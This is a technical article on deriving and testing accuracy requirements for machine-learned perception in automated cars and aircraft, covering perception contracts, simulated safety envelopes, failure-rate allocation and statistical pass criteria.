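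A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. Let h(x, w) be what the component actually reports in state x under environmental conditions w, such as the lighting. The contract must satisfy two conditions:

- *Conformance*: for every state x and every condition w under consideration, h(x, w) lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: if perception returned any values at all from the permitted sets, the closed loop would still meet its safety requirement.

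For the braking car, M(d) can be the set of all estimates up to d + 3.75 m. The calculation above establishes correctness, because at a true distance of 28.25 m every permitted estimate is at most 32 m, so the car has begun to brake. It doesn't establish conformance, which is a claim about the detector.

Together the two conditions imply that the real system is safe, and the proof goes step by step. The system starts in a permitted state. Conformance guarantees that the contract allows the component's first output, so the correctness analysis already covers the next state. The same argument applies to that state and to every later one. The conformance condition has to cover every state the system can reach. Engineers don't know exactly which states those are at the start, but a rough overestimate is enough.

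The conditions conflict. Every detector conforms to a contract that permits any output, but such a contract also permits a crash. A contract that permits only the true value may be correct, but no detector conforms to it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and others start from the system requirement and derive the weakest sufficient assumption without looking at the perception component, as in the braking calculation. Li and colleagues start from the component's measured errors and look for the conditions in which the system can tolerate them, so their result is mainly a limit on the environment, whereas the braking calculation gives a limit on the error.

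### From measured errors to safe conditions

LearnContract, the first part of the method, builds a contract from samples whose true states are known. It describes each permitted set as a ball. Ordinary regression predicts the ball's centre from the true state, which captures any systematic bias. Quantile regression then sets the radius, also from the true state, so that a chosen fraction of the samples falls inside the ball.

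That share is the *empirical conformance*. To relate it to the true share p under the same sampling distribution, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from its expected value. With n independent samples and a measured share p̂, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

> p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

If the last term is to be at most 1 percentage point with δ = 0.1%, n must be about 34,500.

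The second part, DAREPC, short for data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts, looks for conditions in which the learned contract is also correct:

1. It learns a contract for the full range of starting states and environmental conditions.
2. It calculates an outer estimate of all states the system could reach if perception returned any permitted value.
3. If all these states satisfy the requirement, it returns the contract and the conditions.
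4. If, at some moment, all of them break the requirement, it returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
5. If only some of them break it, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes some environmental conditions, learns a new contract and repeats the calculation.

The removal leaves a smaller set of conditions around a nominal one under which at least one starting state is known to be safe. Li and colleagues prove that the process ends if the contract shrinks towards the component's actual output as the conditions narrow, and if the system meets or breaks its requirement by some margin. They tested the first assumption on 80,000 landing samples. After three and six rounds of removal, each new contract lay inside the previous one, as expected.

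In the landing study, a simulated aircraft descends along a 3° path from 2,300 m away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft is required to pass through a series of shrinking boxes, since leaving them would force it to abandon the approach. Two conditions vary: the strength of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale) and the angle of the sun.

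The drone must fly through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation with varying fog and light. Its perception system estimates position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and favours those that match the image. Because the filter depends on earlier images, the researchers sampled along the intended path. They also set a lower target for conformance, explaining that this perception system was highly sensitive.

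| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| target for true conformance | 90% | 70% |
| samples required | about 34,500 (40,000 used) | 5,756 |
| rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| empirical conformance of the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| conformance in new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| runs within the accepted conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| runs outside them that broke it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

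For the drone, the accepted conditions form a rounded region around clear air and full light. The landing system's accepted conditions form a less regular region. The algorithm removed much of the range with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch of nearly normal light with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians to the runway, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but with ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, the sun provided enough extra light for the system to work, so separate limits for brightness and sun angle would not capture how the two interact.

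The accepted landings all began in a narrow range of positions, between 118 and 122 m above the ground. When Li and colleagues widened the height range to between 100 and 140 m and also widened the range of distances from the runway, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead. All 30 simulations from the starting states and conditions it identified broke the requirement.

### Why conformance remains an estimate

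The safety proof applies to a run only if every output conforms to the contract, but a target of 90% allows some outputs that don't. In the 30 new landings, 410 of 30,000 observations fell outside the contract, an average of about 14 per landing. One of the 30 flights left the set of states that the analysis had calculated. It still landed within the requirement, presumably because a few stray estimates push an aircraft only slightly off its path. That is encouraging, but it comes from the simulations, not the proof, and 30 successes in 30 landings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%.

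Conformance is also an average, so a figure of 98.6% does not show how far the other 1.4% of estimates fall outside the contract, or whether they all occur in the last seconds before touchdown.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but LearnContract fits the contract to the same samples it counts. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns a related kind of contract with a neural network, and its bound has an extra term that grows with the number of network parameters. The new simulated runs avoid this problem because the contract was already fixed, though neighbouring observations within a run are not independent.

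Nobody can prove conformance, because the component's output depends on an image, and no formula gives the image for every position, sun angle and patch of fog. Li and colleagues say both perception systems are well beyond what neural network verification tools can handle, so they can only run the component and record its output. The resulting figure holds for the distribution they sampled from, and they list a change in that distribution after deployment as an open problem. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* suggests that imperfect conformance may explain why its contract-based correction during driving failed in 12 of 45 unsafe scenarios.

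A contract therefore divides the safety argument into a part that can be proved mathematically and a part that needs testing. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes the accuracy bound in such contracts as an assumption. This division is useful because a test team can check estimates against M(x) without simulating the whole aircraft. But the statement "the landing is proven safe" leaves out the assumption that the estimates stay within that bound.

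### Mapping the safe region by simulation

Deriving a contract requires a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves and how its controller responds. A planner for city traffic may be too complicated to model this way. Engineers can instead run the unmodified planner in a simulator, feed it errors and record which ones lead to an unsafe outcome.

Philipp, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation-Based Elicitation of Accuracy Requirements for the Environmental Perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how much perception error a prototype planner that had driven in real traffic in Hamburg could tolerate. They used perception error models to define a space of possible inaccuracies and searched it for the "safety envelope", the part in which the planner still behaves safely. They studied a single urban scenario with an oncoming vehicle and derived requirements for how well the car must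 track and locate that vehicle. They judge the method useful for a first set of measurable requirements, which is a reasonable claim given that they studied only one scenario.

Singh and colleagues at NVIDIA describe the procedure in more general terms. At each time step, the program adds an error to the true list of objects and passes the result to the planner. The planner then acts, and the simulator moves the vehicles. A run is safe if the car never comes within a distance r of another object. The error sequences that lead to safe runs form the safe region, and the boundary of this region is the requirement. The procedure uses only scenarios that are safe when a standard car-following model drives the car, so that perception error is a plausible cause of any failure.

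For the braking car, a grid of distance and speed errors would reproduce the curve e + 3s + s²/12 = 3.75 without a derivation. With grid steps of 1 m and 0.5 m/s, the largest safe overestimate of distance is 3 m when the speed estimate is correct, 2 m when the true speed is 0.5 m/s higher than estimated, and zero when it is 1 m/s higher. At 1.5 m/s higher, no grid point is safe. The grid's limits are slightly stricter than the formula's.

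Grids become expensive quickly. With 10 values for each error, n different errors require 10ⁿ runs. If one run takes 10 s, the cost on a single computer is as follows:

| Number of errors varied | Runs | Time at 10 s per run | Time if 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 9 | 1 billion | 317 years | 116 days |

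Nine errors are few, since two position errors and a speed error for each of three vehicles already make nine, even if each error is constant for the whole run. If the errors can change at every time step, as Singh and colleagues intend, each step has its own nine dimensions, so a ten-second scene at 10 steps a second has 900.

Singh and colleagues therefore propose shortcuts. The program can leave out physically absurd errors, such as a car in the sky, and ignore vehicles that could not collide with the test vehicle. It can skip runs whose outcome it can predict from similar ones. A simulator that models only motion, with no camera images, could be 100 to 1,000 times faster. Where the outcome has a continuous score, such as the distance to the nearest object, the program can follow that score towards the boundary instead of filling the whole grid. The paper reports no experiment that measures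 how much these shortcuts save or what they miss.

One suggested starting point is to increase a single error while keeping all the others at zero. This finds the limit for each error alone, but doesn't show whether the system is safe when several errors reach their limits together. In the braking example, it would give limits of 3.75 m and 1.2 m/s, which together lead to a collision. Singh and colleagues recognize that the errors may depend on one another and recommend several rounds of exploration.

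A grid can also miss failures between its points. This doesn't matter for the braking car, since a larger overestimate is always worse. But a planner that chooses between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may be safe with an error of 1 m, unsafe at 1.5 m and safe again at 2 m. Errors that vary over time are even harder to cover, because a grid of constant errors contains none of them. A boundary drawn through safe grid points is therefore an estimate of the allowed deviation, and anyone who uses it should search for failures inside it.

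Singh and colleagues also describe how to turn the region into requirements for separate teams. They split the error into the car's own position, with one limit along the road and another across it, and the detection of other objects. For detection, they set a radius to the front, sides and rear within which the component must classify each object correctly and report a box that sufficiently overlaps the true one. These requirements are easier to test than a boundary in 900 dimensions, but simplifying the region can exclude safe combinations or, if done carelessly, admit unsafe ones.

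### Bounds from control theory

Control engineers have long calculated how a feedback system behaves with noisy sensors. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of calculation to a detector that is noisy and sometimes misses its object. They model the noise as Gaussian and the misses as a Markov chain, a random process that switches between "detected" and "missed" at fixed average rates.

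Let x be the car's deviation from its desired distance and relative speed. If the controller satisfies a certain matrix inequality, the mean of the squared deviation eventually stays below a bound:

> E[‖x‖²] ≤ γ₃c / (γ₁γ₂)

Here c measures how much perception noise reaches the vehicle through the controller, and γ₁ measures how strongly the controller reduces a deviation. The ratio γ₃/γ₂ comes from the function used in the proof and is at least 1. An engineer can fix the deviation the system can tolerate and solve the bound for the noise. For a given controller, c grows with the square of the noise, so halving the noise reduces the bound to a quarter.

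Yan and colleagues tested a controller designed in this way in simulated cruise control, with a desired distance of 5 m to the car in front. In the easier cases, the detector lost that car every 2 s on average and found it again after 0.25 s, so the car went undetected about 11% of the time. In the hardest case, it went undetected about 43% of the time and kept changing speed. The new controller maintained the distance, but the three methods used for comparison, including the Intelligent Driver Model, did not, and there were collisions.

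However, the bound applies to the mean square deviation, not the worst case. Chebyshev's inequality uses it to limit the probability of large deviations, but only weakly. If the mean square were at most 1 m², the chance of being 5 m or more from the desired position at a given moment could still be as high as 1 in 25. With Gaussian noise, no finite limit on the deviation holds with certainty.

The engineer also has to know the noise level and the rates at which the detector misses and recovers the object, all of which change with the weather. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out constant bias, so it does not cover a detector that always overestimates the distance by 4 m, the dangerous fault in the braking example. The method is best suited to frequent small disturbances, and rare large ones need a separate limit.

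### When the planner changes or nobody can meet the limit

Every limit in this section applies only to a particular planner or controller. If a software update lengthens the braking car's reaction time from 0.5 s to 0.7 s, the car travels another 3 m before it brakes, and the allowed deviation falls from 3.75 m to 0.75 m even though the detector is unchanged. *Between environmental perception and decision-making* (Philipp, 2024) therefore derives perception requirements for a given decision-making module in stated scenarios.

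This weakens but doesn't remove one attraction of component limits, the hope of testing perception once and reusing the result. The recorded errors remain valid after a planner update, so testers only have to recalculate the limits and compare the errors with them. That takes seconds with a formula and perhaps months with a large simulation grid. A team that changes its planner every few weeks has good reason to prefer a simple emergency brake with its own formula, even if the main planner is more sophisticated.

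A correct limit can also be too strict to use. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 5 m/s², the braking car needs exactly 32 m, so the allowed deviation is zero. A single requirement for all weather would therefore have to allow no deviation, which no detector could achieve. According to Singh and colleagues, developers often set requirements from experience, conservatively and uniformly for all driving conditions, which leads to over-engineering in some places and too little accuracy in others. In their example, perception on a highway needs both few misses and few ghosts, while in a pedestrian zone few misses might be enough.

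Contracts have a similar problem. Sun and colleagues use an inverse contract, which takes the estimate and gives a set that should contain the true value. A set that includes every possible value is never wrong, but a controller can't use it. Their training procedure therefore penalises large sets as well as wrong ones, with a parameter to balance the two, and accepts that a few sets will be wrong in order to keep them small enough to use. For a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad by camera, fewer than 0.2% of the test samples fell outside the learned sets. With these sets, the controller landed the quadcopter safely despite considerable perception error, while a baseline without them failed to do so.

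When a limit is too strict, the developers can improve the detector, although this cannot help if the allowed deviation is zero. They can also change the rest of the system. Raising the trigger to 40 m allows the braking car 8 m of error on the wet road, but on a dry road it would then stop 13.75 m short of the other vehicle even with perfect perception. Keeping the original trigger but slowing to 12 m/s on the wet road allows 9.6 m. Alternatively, they can exclude wet roads from the operational design domain, much as the landing study excluded glare, or tolerate rare violations if they can justify how rare these must be.

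## Working out how often the limit may be broken

An allowed deviation limits the size of an error. On its own it demands that no larger error ever occurs, and no finite test can show that, because the next approach to a stopped vehicle may be the first violation. Safety targets for whole vehicles don't demand "never" either, since they are rates. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, take the accident rate of the average driver in Germany, about 10⁻⁵ per hour, as the least an automated car should achieve. A component's requirement therefore needs a second number:

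> P(error(x) > ε(x)) ≤ p, for a case x drawn from real operation

Here p is the largest acceptable violation probability. Developers find it by working back from the target for the vehicle:

> p = target rate / (encounters per hour × chance that a violation causes harm)

Suppose the braking car is allowed to hit a stopped vehicle once per million hours, and it comes up behind one every 50 hours. If every violation causes a collision, p is 10⁻⁶ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one violation in 20,000 approaches. In a city where the car meets stopped vehicles ten times as often, the same target allows one violation in 200,000 approaches. The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because an overestimate between 3.75 and 5.75 m makes the car stop less than 2 m from the other vehicle but doesn't cause a collision. To exclude these harmless violations, a developer has to know how large the rarest errors are.

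Ordinary driving can hardly provide enough evidence for such a rate. Showing 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 approaches, even if none of them violates the limit. At one approach per 50 hours, that is three million hours on the road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues add that road testing exposes the public to an unknown risk, and that developers would have to repeat it after changing almost any module. Developers therefore try to turn the vehicle's target into a rate for each component, which they can test separately.

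### An aircraft that must notice No Entry signs

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center works through such a derivation for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. Pai adapted the example from a case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*.

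The derivation starts with the consequences of a failure. The pilot is also looking out for signs, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as "minor", a category that covers effects such as slightly more work for the crew. Aviation guidance allows failures of this severity with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes and divides the permitted probability among them, assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, which halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this target per flight and bases the calculation on one encounter per flight.

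The next step is to count the images in which the network could detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s (30 knots), and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 m away. The pilot's reaction time of 3 s and braking at 6 m/s² take up about 66 m. That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 s, for detection. The network examines 12 images in each encounter. The system confirms a sign once the network has detected it in any 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

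Let q be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If each image is an independent trial, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

> P(failure) = Σ C(12, m) · qᵐ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7, …, 12

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. This probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at q ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. Dmitriev and colleagues had required only 5 detections and allowed a miss probability of 0.19, using a Poisson distribution that Pai considers poorly justified. In the binomial formula, their combination fails in 4 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, twice the target.

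Nobody knows the true value of q, so a test has to estimate it. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, the same bound on sample averages that appears in the work on perception contracts. With a tolerance τ and a probability δ that the estimate is off by more than τ, the number of samples must satisfy

> n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2τ²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and τ to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. With these values, the test needs 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution. He calls this number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of the errors.

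The target depends heavily on the pilot's role. For a related runway sign classifier, Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* assigns assurance level D, for minor failures, if the system announces signs to a pilot in full charge. The level rises to C if the system monitors safety and can trigger emergency stops, and to A or B if it operates autonomously. More severe failures must also be rarer. Yet making the target 100 times stricter would lower the permitted miss probability only from 0.124 to about 0.06, because the formula treats seven misses in one encounter as independent events.

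### When the misses share a cause

Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in nearly the same light. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Pai says that the images are correlated and so do not meet the binomial model's condition of independence.

He doesn't calculate how this could affect the failure rate, but it's easy to work out from his formula. The table shows the two cases he considers, followed by four such calculations that are not from his paper.

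| Assumption about the misses | Average miss probability | Failures per flight | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent, q = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| independent, q = 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.0002 | equal |
| q = 0.5 on 0.1% of flights, 0.1 on the rest | 0.1004 | 0.0004 | 2 times |
| q = 0.5 on 1% of flights, 0.1 on the rest | 0.104 | 0.0039 | nearly 20 times |
| perfectly correlated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 times |
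| least favourable pattern | 0.1 | 0.17 | about 860 times |

With perfect correlation, the network either sees the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, so the system fails as often as it would with a single image. It fails even more often in the worst case, where misses come in groups of exactly seven and the other encounters have none. An average miss probability of 0.1 means 1.2 misses per encounter, so the system then fails in 1.2 / 7, or 17%, of encounters.

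The cases with q = 0.5 are more realistic, since they could describe a few flights on which a low sun hides the sign in half the images. Misses within such a flight are still independent, but the system fails on 39% of these flights. With 1% of flights affected, the average miss probability is only 0.104, well below the 0.124 at which the formula reaches the target. If the network did slightly better on the other flights, with q = 0.096, the average would be 0.1 and the requirement would be met, but the failure rate would still be 0.0039. With q = 0.1 on the other flights, the system would meet the target only if fewer than about one flight in 2,600 had such a low sun.

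Pai defends the assumption by saying that he uses the binomial model only to define the requirements, and he insists that testers verify the component on data with real correlations. He also argues that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from random behaviour are the minimum the component must meet.

The first defence works if the testers score whole encounters. With low sun on 1% of flights, a test of 26,393 encounters would contain about 100 failures, where the target allows about 5, so the testers would see the problem. But one of Pai's requirements is a miss rate of at most 0.1 over the test images, and a test of that requirement alone would barely show the problem, because a miss rate of 0.104 is within the test's tolerance. Also, twelve images from each of 2,200 encounters do not make 26,400 independent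 samples. The second defence is weaker, because a network that is right on 99% of flights and wrong on 1% also lies between the two extremes, yet fails 50 times as often as the target allows.

Pai also leaves out false detections and signs that look like No Entry signs, and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Assuming independence is not always this harmful. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) reports a controlled study with a similar model, in which one hidden event corrupts several perceived features at once. The method treated the features as independent and produced sets of possible states that were supposed to hold 90% of the probability. The true probability never differed from the calculated one by more than 4.4 percentage points. The main drawback was that the sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. An error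 of 4.4 points may be tolerable for a 90% target, but it would be 220 times the entire failure probability permitted for the aircraft.

One remedy is to limit the failure rate in each operating condition instead of on average. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, require the probability of a hazard to stay below a limit in every condition in which the system is allowed to rely on its perception. Their method learns from recorded errors how to group conditions such as weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast, then estimates the error rate in each group, with a margin for sampling error. During operation, a monitor checks for unreliable conditions. For the aircraft, low sun would be a separate group with a failure rate of 39%, and the operator could switch the system off when the sun is low. The method only works if someone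 has recorded the condition that causes the misses.

### Errors and dangerous moments on the motorway

On a motorway there is no fixed number of encounters like the two signs per flight, because the danger comes and goes with the traffic. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, researchers at Intel and Mobileye describe it by the share of time a car spends in dangerous situations. They start from the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision, and assume that a collision requires a perception error during such a situation:

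> collision rate = rate of perception errors × share of time in dangerous situations

They count an overestimated distance as an error only if it changes the verdict on safety. This happens when the true distance is shorter than the safe following distance but the perceived distance is longer. An undetected vehicle counts as infinitely far away.

The researchers took the second factor from drone recordings of German motorways. Cars travelling at 80 to 180 km/h spent 19.9% of their time either behind a braking vehicle or closing in on a slower one with less than 5 s to a collision. On German motorways, human drivers have a collision with severe or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours. To reach a million hours between such collisions, the perception system may make at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe errors per hour. In the paper's introduction, the researchers require only a rate below 10⁻⁵ for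 the same goal, but by the formula, a rate of 10⁻⁵ would lead to a collision every 500,000 hours.

The multiplication is valid only if errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Heavy spray could break this assumption by both hiding the vehicle ahead and making it brake. If every error occurred in a dangerous situation, collisions would be only five times as frequent, compared with 500 times or more for the aircraft. A cautious developer can avoid relying on the assumption by requiring 10⁻⁶ errors per hour.

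A more serious problem is how to count errors, because a limit "per hour" means little until the developers decide what counts as one error. The model treats each frame as a new situation, so one miss that lasts 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses of 5 frames each. The researchers tested a lidar detector, PointPillars, on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in all. That is 12 errors per hour and a collision every 0.4 hours if each frame counts as an error, but about 2 errors per hour and a collision every 2.3 hours if each miss does. Both results are weak evidence about real cars, because they rest on three events, an academic detector and the assumption that every vehicle ahead is standing still.

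The model does not count redundant sensors as reducing risk, but it does rely on a second layer of protection in the planner. It assumes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances, keeps the planner safe when perception is correct, so it leaves out planning errors. It therefore assigns no probability to a car detecting an obstacle and failing to brake.

Popov and colleagues include such failures and also account for duration. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states, defined by its speed (fast or slow), its location (open road or intersection) and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. The car may detect the hazard, detect it late or overlook it. A detected hazard may still lead to an accident, and an overlooked one may resolve itself, for example because the vehicle ahead speeds up.

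The weak point here is the model's estimate of how long a hazard remains overlooked, which averages 0.8 s for fast driving between intersections. If these times follow an exponential distribution, as the researchers assume for changes between driving states, the chance that a hazard remains overlooked for at least 16 s is about 2 in a billion. Kaul and colleagues found a miss of about that length in a public data set, though with a different detector. Long misses are the most likely to cause a crash, so a developer should check the distribution's tail against recorded misses before trusting the accident rate. The model also takes its exposure figures from human drivers, who may get into dangerous situations more or less often than an automated car.

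### Rates for missed vehicles, sizes for wrong distances

A single miss rate for all distances would be too lax nearby or too strict far away. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025) therefore divides a target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, based on American accident figures, among eight distance ranges. It uses simulation to find the share of recorded motorway scenarios in which a one-second miss at each distance would lead to a collision. It then optimises the miss rates to minimise test driving while keeping the total risk within the target. The permitted rate is 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 m and 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 m, but 1.6 × 10⁻³ between 175 and 200 m, about 300 times the nearest range's rate.

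Errors in position and speed have a maximum size, 17 m and about 10 km/h, but no maximum rate. The position limit applies to a car travelling at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h, with a safe distance of 109 m. It allows a collision if the difference in speed at impact is at most 50 km/h. This threshold is debatable, since *MTBF Model for AVs* predicts severe or fatal injuries above 30 km/h. At the paper's braking rate of 6 m/s², the car needs about 6 m to brake from 30 km/h to a stop, so the stricter threshold would reduce the limit from 17 m to about 6 m. If no contact were acceptable, the limit would be zero, because the safe distance includes no margin.

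Yu and colleagues take exposure from the recorded scenarios and assume that planning and actuators add negligible risk, because developers can verify them thoroughly in simulation. They add up the risks from different perception faults as if no two ever occurred together. This is safe because adding the probabilities can't understate the chance that at least one fault occurs. But the calculation leaves out false detections.

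The paper also divides the requirements between camera and lidar using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a joint result among its contributors. It leaves the chance that both sensors fail from a common cause to future work, so the method does not yet show how much safety the second sensor adds. In the final check, a tracker had to meet a limit of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for vehicles between 25 and 50 m away. The paper reports that the tracker missed vehicles in 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of frames and concludes that it met the requirement. The test does not support this conclusion, because the measured figure is more than 20 times the limit and is a share of frames rather than an hourly rate.

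### Arguments without independence

Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid modelling assumptions that they cannot justify from data. Where something is unknown, they assume the worst when arguing that a car is safe, and the best when arguing that it is unsafe. Meeting a component requirement derived from the worst-case assumptions is therefore sufficient for the vehicle to meet its target, even if the rest of the system behaves as badly as those assumptions allow.

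The braking car receives several distance estimates on each approach, so it hits an object only if all the estimates in the critical stretch are too long. If each had a probability of 0.001 of being too long, three independent estimates would all be too long once in a billion approaches. Even if the estimates are not independent, the chance that all three are too long is at most 0.001, because it can't exceed the chance that a given one is. The safety argument uses this larger figure, so it doesn't assume that repeated estimates reduce the risk.

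Exposure is also estimated cautiously. The failure probability is multiplied by an upper estimate of the number of stationary objects per kilometre, which may come from general traffic statistics. If each of the two estimates holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence, whether or not they are independent. The product is valid only if the objects in the perception test resemble those on the road. It would not be valid if, for example, the test used cardboard boxes by day but drivers mostly meet dark tyre fragments at night.

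Applying the same caution to the aircraft means assuming the least favourable pattern of misses. The failure probability is then 12q/7, so the system meets its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ only if q is at most 0.00012. This is about 860 times stricter than Pai's 0.1, and probably beyond any network that has to find a sign in a single camera image. A developer who can reach 0.1 but not 0.00012 needs evidence from whole encounters about how the misses are grouped.

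## Setting the pass criterion for the whole test set

Once the allowed deviation ε(x) and the acceptable violation probability p are known, testers need a rule that turns thousands of measured errors into a pass or a fail. They have to write it down before the first run, because someone who has seen the results can almost always find a condition to exclude or a limit to relax so that the worst case no longer counts as a failure.

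### Before and after the run

Before the test, the team fixes five things:

1. the limit ε(x), as a formula or program that also covers cases in which the component reports nothing
2. the unit of counting, for example one approach to one stopped vehicle
3. the slices to report separately
4. the number of cases n, in total and in each slice
5. the largest number of violations k that still counts as a pass, which is often zero

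After the test, the team calculates a ratio for every case:

> r(x) = error(x) / ε(x)

A ratio above 1 is a violation. Four hypothetical approaches by the braking car illustrate how the ratio puts cases with different limits on one scale.

| Speed | Overestimate | Allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.0 m | 16.67 m | 0.30 |
| 14 m/s | 3.0 m | 6.67 m | 0.45 |
| 15 m/s | 2.0 m | 3.75 m | 0.53 |
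| 16 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.67 m | 0.90 |

The case with the smallest error came closest to breaking the requirement, so an engineer who checked the largest errors first would reach it last. Where ε(x) is zero, as for a missed object, the team records the ratio for any error as infinite. For an underestimate, the team calculates the ratio using the separate limit for underestimates.

The test report lists every violation, and it gives the largest ratio even when there are none. A component whose largest ratio is 0.4 has more margin than one that reached 0.98. The ratios closest to 1 also provide the basis for extrapolating beyond the data.

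### What a clean pass shows

Suppose the true violation probability is p, and the test cases are independent and come from real operation. The chance that none of n cases is a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the p at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This p is the 95% upper limit on the violation probability. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

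| Violation probability to rule out | Cases without a violation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 15,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 |

Showing that the taxiing aircraft meets Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter therefore requires about 15,000 encounters without a failure. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai applies to the much higher miss rate per image, would require about 37 million encounters.

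The 95% means that a component worse than the limit would pass such a test less than one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this component is good enough, which also depends on what its developers knew beforehand. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn that using the usual ready-made priors for that knowledge can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions from failure-free tests. Instead, they start from a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁵", and assume the least favourable distribution that agrees with it.

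For that belief and a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 10% just above the target. After n clean cases, the confidence that the component meets the target is

> 0.9 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1 · (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

which reaches 95% at about 3,900 cases. If the developers are only 50% sure at the start, they need about 15,500. The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, so they have to justify it from the way they built and verified the network.

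If the test does turn up violations, say k of them, the exact upper limit is the p that solves

> Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, k

The left-hand side is the chance of at most k violations. When p is small, the solution is about 4.7/n for one violation, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three.

### The paradox of the maximum

A component with a violation probability of 10⁻⁴ per case has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without a violation, but only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000. A bare "no violations" rule therefore gives its developer a reason to test as little as possible. A rival component with ten times the violation probability still has a 37% chance of passing the 1,000-case test, so someone who prefers the product with "no violations in testing" can easily end up with the worse one.

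The largest ratio has the same defect, because adding cases can raise it but never lower it. It is a fair comparison of two components only if both were tested on the same number of cases.

The simplest remedy is to derive the number of test cases, n, from the target before the test, so that a system that has to show a violation rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ can't pass on 1,000 cases. It also helps to publish the upper limit on the violation rate next to the verdict. Three violations in 30,000 cases give a limit of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, while no violations in 1,000 cases give 3 × 10⁻³, so the test that "failed" supports a limit more than ten times lower.

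Requiring zero violations in exactly 15,000 cases also fails many good components. A component with half the permitted violation probability passes only 22% of the time. Developers can make good components more likely to pass by running more cases and allowing a few violations. In every row of the following table, a component with a violation probability of exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴ passes 5% of the time.

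| Violations allowed | Cases needed | Passes if true p is 10⁻⁴ | Passes if true p is 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |
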